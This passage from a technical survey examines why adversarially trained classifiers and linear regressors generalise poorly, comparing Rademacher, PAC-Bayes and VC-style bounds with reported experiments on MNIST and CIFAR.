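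Chen and colleagues prove that, when ε is below μ, the extra test loss from robust training rises at least until n reaches the larger of 2 ln(1/(1 − ε/μ)) × (σ/μ)² and 1.5 × (σ/μ)², which is n = 18 in this example. This extra loss must fall once n passes a similar expression with an extra constant, whose value they don't give. The turning point grows without bound as ε approaches μ, and when ε is larger than μ, the extra loss rises with every new example. With several coordinates, the theorem applies when ε is below the smallest positive μ or above the largest.

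The last two columns of the table are exact train-test gaps. The standard and robust gaps are equal here because the attacker adds the same ε|w| to the training loss and the test loss. With 25 examples, the gap grows about 11-fold, from 0.014 at ε = 0 to 0.16 at ε = 1, so in this model adversarial training widens the gap itself and not merely a bound on it. The gap falls to 0.007 at ε = 2, where the weight is nearly always zero and there is almost nothing left to overfit. Yu and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall in the variance of image classifiers.

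Adversarial training can have a lower expected error than ordinary training with the same number of samples. In linear regression with one Gaussian input and a single training example, the ordinary estimate divides by an input that may be close to zero, so its expected squared error is infinite. Adversarial training gives a more stable estimate with a finite error.

### When more data makes the robust model itself worse

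An adversarially trained model may fall further behind an ordinary one only because the ordinary model is improving faster. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* therefore studies the adversarially trained model alone. The paper uses "generalisation error" to mean that model's expected standard loss on new data, without subtracting the training loss.

For Gaussian data and the linear loss, the paper reports three regimes. Under a weak attack, more data always helps. Under a medium attack, with ε a little below μ, the loss falls, rises and falls again as data is added (double descent). Under a strong attack, more data eventually hurts. But the proof uses Chen and colleagues' incorrect formula for the robust weights, and here the error changes the result. With the correct weights, the loss falls steadily for every ε below μ, so there is no double descent.

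The harm from strong attacks remains. With μ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 1.5, the expected loss is −0.30 with four examples and −0.16 with 16, and it approaches zero as the data grow. In a small sample, u sometimes exceeds 1.5 by chance, which gives the model a useful weight. As the sample grows, u settles near 1 and adversarial training reliably discards the feature.

Two other results in the paper don't depend on the faulty formula. In simulations that count classification errors, with μ = σ = 1, the error rose and then fell for ε between 0.7 and 1. The paper also proves that more data hurts in what it calls the Manhattan model. This model has N columns, each with a positive point at height μ and a negative point at −μ. The classifier is a boundary whose height can differ between columns and stays at zero in columns without data.

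Suppose ε is larger than 2μ and the first training example is a positive point. To protect it, adversarial training moves the boundary in that column down to μ − ε. This is below the negative point, so the model misclassifies that point. Each newly sampled column adds one such error. With ten columns, the expected standard error rises from zero with no data to 5% after one example, 33% after ten and 44% after 20.

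An attacker this strong can move a point of one class past the nearest point of the other, so no model can fully satisfy the training objective. An attacker probably can't do this on CIFAR-10 at the usual radius of 8/255, or 0.031. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites measurements showing that images from different classes are at least about 0.21 apart in the ℓ∞ norm.

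### Fitting attacked data and still generalising

In benign overfitting, a model fits its training data perfectly, including the noise, but still does well on new data. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, prove that this can still occur under adversarial training. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to weight each patch. The proof is for a simplified version with one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer.

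Each artificial image has one patch containing a signal, and the other patches contain only Gaussian noise. The signal is one of two perpendicular vectors of length ‖μ‖, depending on the image's class. The attacker can move every patch by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is ‖μ‖/(σ√d), where σ is the noise level and d is the dimension of a patch.

If ε is small, at most of order ‖μ‖ divided by the logarithm of the attention layer's width, training proceeds much as it would without an attacker. Attention learns to favour the signal patch. Provided that n × SNR² is at least some constant, the adversarial training loss becomes as small as desired, and the robust test error is at most

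exp( −C · d · SNR² · (1 − ε/‖μ‖)² )

for some constant C. At moderate radii, up to a constant times ‖μ‖, the attack stops attention from learning anything, so every patch counts about equally and the transformer behaves like a linear model. The same error bound holds, but training takes as many times longer as there are patches and needs a stronger signal or more data. Once ε reaches ‖μ‖, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

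That last threshold overstates how large a change the defender can withstand. Because the two signals are perpendicular, the attacker can move both to their midpoint with a change of only 0.71‖μ‖. The classes then look identical and the robust error is at least 50%, so the moderate regime must end before that point.

Zhang and colleagues trained on 2 to 22 artificial images with an attack radius of 0.05‖μ‖. Accuracy rose from low to high roughly where n × SNR² passed a constant, as the theorem predicts. They report the same pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet with noise added to the images.

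The theorem has little bearing on ordinary training on CIFAR-10, because it requires the dimension to be much larger than the square of the number of examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each. The theorem's artificial data also have no wrong labels, which are the hardest thing to overfit without harm. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Hao and Zhang, which found that when regression models fit noisy data, their predictions change too sharply between nearby inputs, and this raises their adversarial loss.

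Shi and colleagues do allow wrong labels. They consider deep networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. They require the radius ε to be less than a sixth of the smallest distance between two training inputs. The classes must also be at least 2ε apart, and the probability of each label must vary smoothly and stay away from one half.

Under these conditions, infinitely many networks minimise the adversarial training loss and still have a low robust test error. The number of parameters only has to grow in proportion to the number of examples. To fit a wrongly labelled example under attack, a network must give the wrong answer throughout a box of width 2ε around it. A new input that falls in the box is misclassified, and an attacker can push any input from a surrounding box of width 4ε into it. In two dimensions, with ε = 0.01 and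 100 wrong labels, the small boxes cover 4% of the unit square and the large ones 16%. In d dimensions, each large box has 2^d times the volume of the small one inside it.

Shi and colleagues call this difference between robust and standard test performance the "robust generalization gap". The robust train-test gap is also small, since it cannot exceed the robust test error.

The proof assumes that inputs are spread fairly evenly over the unit cube. With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 8/255, boxes of width 4ε around 50,000 points fill less than 10^(−2,700) of the cube, so wrong labels would do practically no damage. The gaps measured on CIFAR-10 are far larger than this implies, presumably because photographs occupy a tiny and very uneven part of the cube. The theorem also shows only that good networks exist, and gradient descent may well find one of the many others that fit the attacked training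 set equally well.

### Sample sizes that hold for every distribution

All the results so far depend on the distribution of the data. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, ask how many examples are enough regardless of the distribution. For ordinary learning, the answer depends on the VC dimension v of the class of classifiers, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If some classifier in the class makes no errors, achieving an error of at most α with probability 1 − β takes on the order of (v + ln(1/β))/α examples. If none is perfect, getting within α of the lowest error in the class takes on the order of (v + ln(1/β))/α² examples.

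Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that the same formulas hold for robust error, up to constant factors and for any set of allowed perturbations. The best earlier bounds could be exponentially larger in v. Slightly earlier, Omar Montasser independently proved the result for the case where a perfect classifier exists.

For every possible subset of the training examples, the method finds the classifier in the class with the lowest robust training error on that subset. The final prediction is a majority vote of these classifiers, with one vote per subset. The error bound comes from leaving out one example at a time and counting how often the vote over subsets of the remaining examples fails on the one left out.

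Suppose this happens for q of the n examples, and that a perfect robust classifier exists. For each of the q, there is an attacked version that at least half of the classifiers trained without the example get wrong. Every classifier trained with the example gets that version right, so a mistake on it means the example was missing from the subset. Many subsets must produce many such mistakes, but a class of VC dimension v can produce only a limited number of patterns of mistakes, and each pattern with many mistakes can come from only a few subsets. Comparing these counts gives q ≤ 60v, so the vote fails on at most a fraction 60v/n of the left-out examples.

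This is consistent with the √d penalty in the Gaussian model. Linear classifiers without an offset have VC dimension d, so with d = 10,000 and α = 0.01, a guarantee for every distribution takes around a million examples, ignoring constants, with or without an attacker. The Gaussian model is a much easier distribution, where ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs seven.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee a small gap for adversarial training as people practise it, because that produces one model rather than a vote. In 2019, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro constructed a class of VC dimension one that contains a perfect robust classifier, but on which every method that must choose a single member of the class can fail. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether voting among adversarially trained networks would reduce robust overfitting.

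## Networks with bounded weights: radius times norm

Unlike the VC dimension, most certificates for neural networks depend on the size of the weights, because a network with small weights cannot change its output much when its input changes. When an attacker can perturb the input, these certificates depend on the product of the perturbation radius and the size of the weights.

### The linear case

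A linear classifier's margin on an example with label y = ±1 is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is right. As in the Gaussian model, the worst ℓ∞ attack pushes every coordinate against the sign of its weight, so

worst-case margin = y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Against an attacker limited by some other norm, the margin falls by ε times the dual norm of w, which is the largest value of w·δ over all changes δ of length 1. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ₁, and ℓ₂ is its own dual. With w = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, an ℓ∞ attacker takes 0.7 off the margin and an ℓ₂ attacker takes 0.5.

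Adversarial Rademacher complexity is the Rademacher complexity of these worst-case margins, or of the losses computed from them. If the loss changes by at most L when the margin changes by 1, the complexity of the losses is at most L times that of the margins, so it is enough to study margins. The coin-tossing search now looks for the weights that maximise

Σᵢ σᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖₁ Σᵢ σᵢ

The first part is the search without an attacker. In the second part, Σᵢ σᵢ is the surplus of +1s over −1s, typically about √n in size. When there are more −1s than +1s, a larger ‖w‖₁ makes the second part add more to the quantity being maximised.

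How much it gains depends on how large ‖w‖₁ can be. If the class contains all weights with ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, the maximum is W·d^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Write C for the ordinary complexity and C_adv for the adversarial one. Yin and colleagues proved that

max{ C, c·εW·d^(1/q)/√n } ≤ C_adv ≤ C + εW·d^(1/q)/√n

for some constant c between 0 and 1 that is the same for every problem. With a limit on the Euclidean length of the weights, the extra term grows like √d. With a limit on ‖w‖₁ itself, q is infinite and the dimension drops out. Justin Khim and Po-Ling Loh independently found a similar upper bound in 2018, without the matching lower bound. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri later treated attackers limited by other norms, as well as networks with two layers.

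The published proof contains the same error as the one by Chen and colleagues. For some coin tosses, the proof reverses the sign of a weight that should be zero. The error has only a slight effect here. After correction, the extra term in the upper bound is half as large, and the lower bound holds with c at about 0.35.

### A complexity that grows while the gap does not

The term ε‖w‖₁ is the same for every example, so it lowers the average margin on the training data and the expected margin on new data by the same amount. For any given classifier, the difference between those two margins therefore does not depend on ε. The complexity rises with ε only because the coin tosses rarely balance exactly, so the lower bound does not by itself show that attacks make generalisation harder.

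When losses lie between 0 and 1, complexity closely tracks the largest gap in a class, up to a term of order 1/√n. But the theorem is about margins, which can be far larger than 1.

With a curved loss, the attack can change the gap, because it moves examples to a steeper or flatter part of the curve. Even then, a certificate for linear classifiers doesn't need the √d. For classifiers that share one value t of ε‖w‖₁, the attack only shifts the loss curve sideways by t. The curve gets no steeper, so the ordinary complexity C is enough to certify them all. Repeating this for a fine grid of K values of t covers every classifier in the class, but changes ln(1/β) to ln(K/β), as happens when training chooses among K candidates. K is roughly εW·d^(1/q)·√n, so the dimension enters only through a logarithm. With CIFAR-10's dimension and radius, 50,000 examples, L = 1 and a Euclidean limit of W = 100,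 the extra term falls from 0.78 to about 0.02, and C is unchanged.

So the dimension dependence that Yin and colleagues call unavoidable is unavoidable in the complexity of the margins, but a certificate can avoid it. This fits an earlier result that they cite. Daniel Cullina and colleagues showed that the VC dimension of linear classifiers does not rise under attack.

They also trained linear classifiers on 1,000 random MNIST digits and found that the robust gap was wider for images with more pixels. They enlarged each image by replacing every pixel with four pixels of half its value, which keeps the Euclidean length of the image the same. The attacker could still change each pixel by ε, which was now twice as large relative to the pixel's value. For a linear classifier, adversarial training on the enlarged images at radius ε is equivalent to training on the originals at 2ε. The experiment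 is therefore evidence that the gap itself widens with the radius, but it provides little evidence about the effect of dimension.

A penalty on the absolute size of the weights narrowed the robust gap, both for the linear classifiers and for a four-layer network trained on all of MNIST. The plots show only the gap, not the robust test error. Rice and colleagues found that heavy penalties on CIFAR-10 can close the gap while increasing the robust test error.

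### An attacked input that depends on every layer

A network with l layers computes

f(x) = W_l ρ( W_{l−1} ρ( … ρ(W₁x) … ) )

where each Wⱼ is a matrix of weights and ρ is a simple function applied to every number, such as ReLU. Suppose the Frobenius norm of Wⱼ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most Mⱼ, and no input is longer than B. Without an attacker, one can bound the complexity by peeling off one layer at a time. Removing the last layer of a ReLU network costs a factor of at most 2M_l and leaves a network with l − 1 layers. What remains at the end is a linear model with complexity at most BM₁/√n. The result is of order B·2^l·M₁M₂…M_l/√n, and a refinement from 2018 by Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir replaces 2^l by √l.

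Each step of this argument requires the shallower network to receive the same n inputs as the deeper one. This condition fails under attack because the worst perturbation of an image depends on all l layers, and it is generally not the worst one for the network that remains after the last layer is removed. The remaining quantity is therefore not the adversarial complexity of a shallower network, and the recursion stops at the first step.

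For several years researchers worked around the maximum in the adversarial loss. Khim and Loh replaced the loss with a larger substitute that contains no maximum, and Yin and colleagues did the same, by a different method, for networks with one hidden layer. The resulting certificates bound the robust test loss but not the robust gap, because their training term is the substitute loss, which can be well above the loss that adversarial training minimised. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri kept the true adversarial loss and analysed the optimal attack directly, but their approach doesn't extend beyond two layers.

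Xiao and colleagues allow any depth and keep the true loss. They use a covering argument, which picks a finite list of networks such that every network in the class behaves almost like one on the list. Checking that two networks behave alike requires comparing their outputs under attack, but the attacker generally chooses a different perturbation for each. They therefore find a single perturbed input, called an intermediate adversarial example, at which the two networks differ by at least as much as their worst cases do.

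Suppose two one-weight models score an input x by 2x and −x, the right answer is a high score, and the attacker can move x = 1 to any point between 0.5 and 1.5. The worst score of the 2x model is 1, at x = 0.5, and the worst score of the −x model is −1.5, at x = 1.5, so the worst scores differ by 2.5. At x = 1.5, which gives the lower of the two worst scores, the models score 3 and −1.5, a difference of 4.5. The difference at this point can never be smaller than the difference between the worst scores, because the 2x model scores at least its worst score there. The difference at x = 0.5 is only 1.5, which is smaller than the difference between the worst scores.

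When both networks receive the same input, the usual layer-by-layer comparison again applies, replacing the first network's matrices with the second's one at a time and adding up the changes in the output. Replacing Wⱼ by a matrix at distance δ changes the output by at most δ(B + ε) times the product of the other layers' norms. The attack affects this bound only through B + ε, the greatest possible length of a perturbed input.

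### The bounds for deep networks

The covering argument has a price. Ordinary proofs cover the outputs of each layer on the n training inputs. Those outputs now move with the attack, so Xiao and colleagues cover the weight matrices themselves. The logarithm of the number of matrices needed for one layer is proportional to its number of entries, and the square root of the total number of entries ends up in the result. The adversarial Rademacher complexity is at most of order

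(B + ε) · h · √(l log l) · M₁M₂…M_l / √n

Here n is the number of training examples, l the number of layers and h the width of the widest layer, counting the input as a layer. The formula is for attackers limited by the ℓ₂ norm. For ℓ∞ attackers, B becomes the largest absolute value of any input coordinate and the bound gains a factor of √d. For two layers, the bound is slightly better than Awasthi, Frank and Mohri's, which has an additional √(log n).

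The paper also gives a lower bound of order

(B + ε) · M₁M₂…M_l / √n

The proof constructs a case in which ρ leaves its input unchanged and every layer after the first multiplies a single number by Mⱼ. The network is then a linear classifier with a weight vector of length up to M₁M₂…M_l, so the linear theorem applies. The lower bound therefore holds for some choice of ρ and some dataset, but not necessarily for ReLU networks on photographs. Yin and colleagues had earlier proved a lower bound for ReLU networks, in which ε is also multiplied by √d. All these lower bounds concern the complexity of margins. In the linear construction, ε contributes the same constant shift as before, so the bound doesn't show that any gap grows.

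The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of h√(l log l). This is about 23,000 for a 19-layer network whose widest layer is its input, a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. Researchers do not yet know how much of that factor is due to the networks and how much is due to the proof.

### Certificates from noisy weights

PAC-Bayes theory leads to a similar product. The posterior is the trained weights plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, and the prior is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation around zero. The KL divergence is then the sum of the squared weights divided by 2s², so more noise gives a better certificate. But the noise must be weak enough to leave the network's margins almost unchanged, or the certificate would no longer apply to the trained network. Large weights amplify the noise as it passes through the layers, so they require a smaller s, which increases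 the KL divergence further.

Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, applied this method to adversarial training. They measure each layer by its spectral norm ‖Wⱼ‖₂, the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. Their bounds are for particular attacks, such as a single gradient step of length ε. The direction of that step depends on the weights, and where the gradient is close to zero, a little noise can turn it completely around. The theorem therefore assumes that the gradient of the loss is at least κ in length at every point the attacker can reach. For the single-step attack, this multiplies the bound by

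1 + (ε/κ) · ‖W₁‖₂‖W₂‖₂…‖W_l‖₂ · Σⱼ ‖W₁‖₂…‖Wⱼ‖₂

With five layers of spectral norm 2 and ε = κ, the factor is 1,985. The bound grows without limit as κ approaches zero. Farnia and colleagues found that gradient lengths on training images were compatible with the assumption for networks with limited spectral norms, but the theorem requires it to hold at all reachable points. The theorem also excludes ReLU. A certificate against one attack does not cover a stronger attack.

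Xiao, Sun and Luo, in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023), removed the assumption. They compare the worst-case margins of the noisy and the noiseless network, using the same common-input argument as the Rademacher proof. Let γ be a margin chosen by the analyst. The robust test error exceeds the share of training images with a worst-case margin below γ by at most a term of order

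(B + ε) · l · √(h ln(lh)) · ‖W₁‖₂‖W₂‖₂…‖W_l‖₂ · √( Σⱼ ‖Wⱼ‖²_F/‖Wⱼ‖²₂ ) / (γ√n)

plus a small logarithmic term, where ‖Wⱼ‖_F is the Frobenius norm. At ε = 0, this is the bound that Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro had proved for ordinary training in 2017. The attacker changes B to B + ε and nothing else. Xiao, Sun and Luo conclude that the other extra terms in earlier adversarial bounds came from the mathematics, and do not explain why robust generalisation is poor.

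The Rademacher bound in the 2026 paper is often the weaker of the two because it multiplies Frobenius norms, and a matrix's Frobenius norm is never smaller than its spectral norm. In a network with five layers of width 100 that stretch all directions equally, each Frobenius norm is ten times the spectral norm, so the product of the Frobenius norms is 100,000 times the product of the spectral norms.

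### Weight norms in trained networks

To apply such a bound to a trained network, we replace the Mⱼ with the network's actual norms. The product of these norms is not informative by itself, because doubling the last layer's weights doubles the product and every score without changing any prediction. Xiao and colleagues therefore divided the product by a margin γ, which also doubles. They set γ to the margin that 95% of the training images exceed, using attacked images for the adversarially trained networks.

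Across 88 VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the ratio of norms to margins was consistently larger after adversarial training, because the norms were much larger and the margins somewhat smaller.

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step, gives some control over the norms. For VGG-16 and VGG-19, adversarial training with weight decay produced smaller norms and a narrower robust gap than training without it. But the networks fitted the attacked training images less well as the decay increased. The margin was negative at settings of 0.006 and above, and at 0.009 both training and test error reached 90%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

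The norm figure was smallest in these trials at a weight decay of 0.004, where it was 6.01 × 10¹², still about three times the 1.90 × 10¹² for ordinary training. The paper calls this figure the weight norm, but it also reports that the norm kept falling at stronger settings, so the figure is probably the norm divided by the margin.

Xiao, Sun and Luo calculated the PAC-Bayes bound for ordinary and adversarially trained VGG networks and measured the gaps alongside:

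| Dataset | Standard gap, ordinary training | Bound | Robust gap, adversarial training | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.13 points | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 9.67 points | 3.23 × 10⁴ |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.21 points | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 51.41 points | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.61 points | 3.41 × 10¹¹ | 78.82 points | 1.66 × 10¹³ |

Any bound above 1 is vacuous. The bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so if the norms and margins stayed the same, getting the robust bound for CIFAR-10 below 1 would take about 2 × 10²⁶ training images.

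A vacuous bound could still be a useful guide if it rose and fell with the gap. Within each row, the larger bound does go with the wider gap, but the two do not grow in proportion. On MNIST, the gap is 8.6 times as wide after adversarial training and the bound only 2.4 times as large, while on CIFAR-100 the gap is 3.3 times as wide and the bound 49 times as large. The mismatch on CIFAR-100 arises partly because a gap cannot exceed 100 points. That limit does not explain the mismatch across rows, where the robust gap on MNIST and the standard gap on CIFAR-10 are nearly equal but their bounds differ by a factor of about 41,000.

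### Which factor could explain the gap?

Xiao and colleagues apply their formulas to the VGG-19 gaps. They attribute the rise in the standard gap from 10.45 to 26.34 points to larger weight norms. They attribute the further rise to the robust gap of 58.90 points to the remaining factors, which are (B + ε)h√(l log l) in the adversarial bound and B√l in the standard one.

That second attribution is hard to accept. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 8/255, B + ε is only about 3% larger than B. The factor h is larger, but it comes from covering the weight matrices and would remain at ε = 0. The standard bound lacks it because Golowich and colleagues used a different proof method. The PAC-Bayes bounds use the same proof for standard and adversarial training, and they differ only by the 3% increase from B to B + ε.

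The norms can't explain the rise from 26.34 to 58.90 either, because both figures describe the same network with the same weights. That leaves the margin, which would have to be about 2.2 times smaller on attacked images than on unchanged ones if the gap were proportional to the bound. This is quite possible, but Xiao and colleagues use one margin for both cases, so their figures can't confirm it.

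Any explanation of the difference between the two kinds of training must therefore rest mostly on the norms, but the evidence for their role is a correlation, and adversarial training changes a great deal besides the norms. The correlation is also odd. A product of norms limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes, yet the networks with the larger products are the ones that withstand attack on their training images. The product therefore doesn't measure how sensitive these networks are near the training data.

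### Capping the norms directly

Farnia and colleagues ran a more direct test in which they scaled down any layer whose spectral norm exceeded a cap during training. They chose the cap using 500 held-out images. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy rose in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and attack they tried, and stayed the same in the other.

They compared several methods on AlexNet, an early image classifier, with an ℓ₂ attacker of radius 2.44. The accuracies are for attacked images:

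| Method | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 48% | 52 points |
| Dropout | 99% | 52% | 47 points |
| Batch normalisation | 100% | 54% | 46 points |
| Loose cap (actual norms about 7.6) | 100% | 55% | 45 points |
| Spectral cap of 1.6 | 92% | 60% | 32 points |
| Weight decay | 84% | 55% | 29 points |

The loose cap came from an older method that was also meant to hold the norms at 1.6. It measures the small filter that slides across the image instead of the whole operation, so the two filtering layers ended up with norms of 7.72 and 7.45. As the norms fell, the gap narrowed from 52 points to 45 and then to 32. This is better evidence that the norms contribute to the gap than any comparison between ordinary and adversarial training.

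Some of that narrowing came from a poorer fit to the training images, but this did not happen with two larger networks. With a cap, a residual network's robust training accuracy rose from 99% to 100% and its robust test accuracy from 49% to 55%. For Inception, another image classifier, robust training accuracy rose from 99% to 100% and robust test accuracy from 53% to 58%. So capping the norms can narrow the gap without harming the fit, but in these cases by only about five points out of fifty. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs but does not cap the norms, narrowed the gap about as much for AlexNet.

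The cap changed the bound far more than the gap. For AlexNet, it made the bound about 100,000 times smaller under adversarial training and about 100 times smaller under ordinary training. Under ordinary training, accuracy was 100% on the training set and 79% on the test set with or without the cap, so the gap did not change.

On MNIST, a cap on the weights raised robust accuracy but widened the generalisation gap. Without the cap, a small network with one hidden layer, trained against single-step attacks, had a robust accuracy of 88% on both training and test images. With it, robust accuracy rose to 100% on training images and 96% on test images.

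It is unclear why adversarial training should enlarge the norms. Xiao and colleagues suggest that networks with small norms cannot fit the attacked training images, so training has to increase the norms, but they have not tested this on a large scale. In simpler models, adversarial training favours smaller weights. An attacker can reduce a linear classifier's margin by ε‖w‖₁, which penalises large weights, and in least-squares regression adversarial training shrinks the weights.

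## Least-squares regression under attack: a loss that can be written down

In least-squares regression with a linear predictor, the best attack has a simple formula. We can therefore calculate the adversarial loss, its spread and, in some cases, the robust gap, without relying on a bound.

### The worst perturbation

A linear predictor estimates y by θᵀx and leaves a residual u = y − θᵀx. As with a linear classifier, an attacker with a Euclidean radius of ε can move the prediction by up to ε‖θ‖ in either direction, by shifting x along θ. The best choice is to push the prediction further from the label, which adds ε‖θ‖ to the size of the residual:

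adversarial loss = (|u| + ε‖θ‖)² = u² + 2ε‖θ‖·|u| + ε²‖θ‖²

The first term is the standard loss, and the last is a penalty on the weights that is the same for every example. The middle term is larger for examples that the model already predicts badly, because squared error gets steeper as the residual grows. If ε‖θ‖ = 0.5, the attack raises the loss from 0 to 0.25 for a perfect prediction, and from 4 to 6.25 for a prediction with a residual of 2.

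As with the linear loss, a term that is the same for every example cancels out of the robust gap, so only the cross term is left:

robust gap = standard gap + 2ε‖θ‖ × (expected |u| on new data − average |u| on training data)

This holds for any linear predictor, any training method and any distribution with finite expected loss. In the one-weight example with θ = 1.5 and ε = 0.5, the average |u| is 0.75 on the training data and 1 on new data. The cross term adds 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, raising the gap from 0.50 to 0.88. The bounds for networks also contained a product of radius and norm, but here the product is part of the gap itself. The cross term usually widens the gap, because training makes residuals smaller on the training data than on new data.

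### The spread of the loss

Suppose the residual is Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ², and write a for ε‖θ‖. The adversarial loss then has

mean = τ² + 2√(2/π)·aτ + a²

variance = 2τ⁴ + 4√(2/π)·aτ³ + 4(1 − 2/π)·a²τ²

The first part of the variance comes from u², the last from the cross term, and the middle part from the fact that both are large for the same examples. With τ = 1, the formulas give:

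| a | Mean | Variance | Standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 2.05 | 3.96 | 1.99 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 3.60 | 6.65 | 2.58 | 0.72 |

Averaging over n independent examples divides the standard deviation by √n. With 100 examples, the average loss of a fixed predictor typically differs from its expected value by about 0.14 without an attacker and by 0.26 when a = 1. Estimating the expected loss with the same absolute precision therefore takes 3.3 times as many examples under attack as without it. For the same percentage precision, the attacked case needs only about a quarter as many examples as the unattacked one, because the attack increases the mean loss by a larger factor than the standard deviation.

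A larger spread alone does not create a gap, because the expected gap of a predictor fixed in advance is zero for every value of a. The spread still matters for certificates, and Sabanayagam and colleagues build theirs from the exponential moments of this loss.

### How training responds

The table treats *a* as fixed, but adversarial training can reduce it by shrinking the weights. Suppose the label is θ*ᵀx plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.25, the features are independent Gaussians of variance 1, ‖θ*‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5. Then the residual variance of a predictor θ is τ² = 0.25 + ‖θ − θ*‖².

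Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, prove that the predictor with the lowest expected adversarial loss in this model is θ*/(1 + λ), where

λ = (ε² + √(2/π)·ε·τ/‖θ‖) / (1 + √(2/π)·ε·‖θ‖/τ)

Both τ and ‖θ‖ depend on λ, so one has to solve the equation numerically. Here λ = 0.37, and the best robust predictor is 0.73θ*. Ridge regression, which adds λ‖θ‖² to the average standard loss, would give the same predictor with this λ and unlimited data.

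| Predictor | Loss | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard deviation ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ* | Standard | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.41 |
| θ* | Adversarial | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 0.73θ* | Standard | 0.32 | 0.46 | 1.41 |
| 0.73θ* | Adversarial | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

From the first row to the last, the standard deviation doubles, but its ratio to the mean falls from 1.41 to 0.89. Smaller weights lower the mean adversarial loss from 0.90 to 0.79, but they raise the standard deviation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.70, because they leave more of the signal in the residual.

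The increase due to robustness here is 0.32 − 0.25 = 0.07. It remains even with infinite data, when every train-test gap is zero. It depends on the attacker choosing the worst direction, because a random change of length ε moves the prediction by only about ε‖θ‖/√d. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that the increase vanishes in high dimensions if the predictor only has to withstand most perturbations rather than all.

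### A penalty that adjusts to the noise

The lasso is similar to ridge regression but penalises ‖θ‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, compared both methods with adversarial training on records of 442 diabetes patients. An ℓ∞ attacker replaces ‖θ‖ in the loss with ‖θ‖₁, and training against it gave almost the same weights as the lasso. Training against a Euclidean attacker gave weights much like those of ridge regression, except at large radii. Adversarial training sets every weight to zero once ε reaches ‖Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ‖/Σᵢ|yᵢ|, whereas ridge regression only shrinks them towards zero.

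The correspondence is exact when all labels are positive, the inputs average to zero, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its label. The average |u| then equals the average label, so the cross term is a constant times ε‖θ‖.

The cross term multiplies the norm by the average residual, so the penalty gets stronger when the labels are noisier. A lasso user has to know the noise level σ to choose the right penalty. By contrast, Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training against an ℓ∞ attacker achieves the same error rate, of order σ√(ln d/n), with a radius of order √(ln d/n) that doesn't depend on σ. *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (2024) proves a faster rate, s·ln d/n, when only s of the true weights are nonzero and the inputs meet a standard condition. No method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

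These guarantees concern prediction on unchanged inputs, and they let the training radius shrink as the training set grows. A defender can't shrink the radius this way, because the attacker's radius stays the same. The best training radius may still differ from the test radius, as Ribeiro and colleagues found in some of their simulations.

The similarity to ridge regression also holds during training. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analyses stochastic gradient descent that sees a new example at every step. With many dimensions, its adversarial loss evolves, up to constant factors, as it would in ordinary least squares with a ridge penalty and a learning rate that both change during training. Both depend on the ratio of ‖θ‖ to the typical residual, the ratio that also appears in the formula for λ. If this ratio converges, the final weights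 solve a ridge regression.

### The gaps when data are plentiful

Weights trained on a finite sample scatter around the best predictor because they partly fit the noise in that sample. When n is much larger than d, and d is itself large, a standard large-sample approximation gives the resulting gaps. For adversarial training in the Gaussian model,

robust gap ≈ (d/n) · 2R / (1 + ε² + √(2/π)·ε·(‖θ‖/τ + τ/‖θ‖))

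where R is the lowest achievable expected adversarial loss, and θ and τ belong to the predictor that achieves it. A stronger attack raises R, so each example pulls harder on the weights. It also raises the denominator, which measures how steeply the expected loss increases as the weights move away from their best values. At ε = 0, the formula gives 2σ²d/n, where σ² is the noise variance, as ordinary least squares should.

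With the same signal and noise as before, the gaps are d/n times these numbers:

| ε | Best robust predictor | Standard gap, ordinary training | Standard gap, adversarial training | Robust gap, ordinary training | Robust gap, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | θ* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.88θ* | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.73θ* | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
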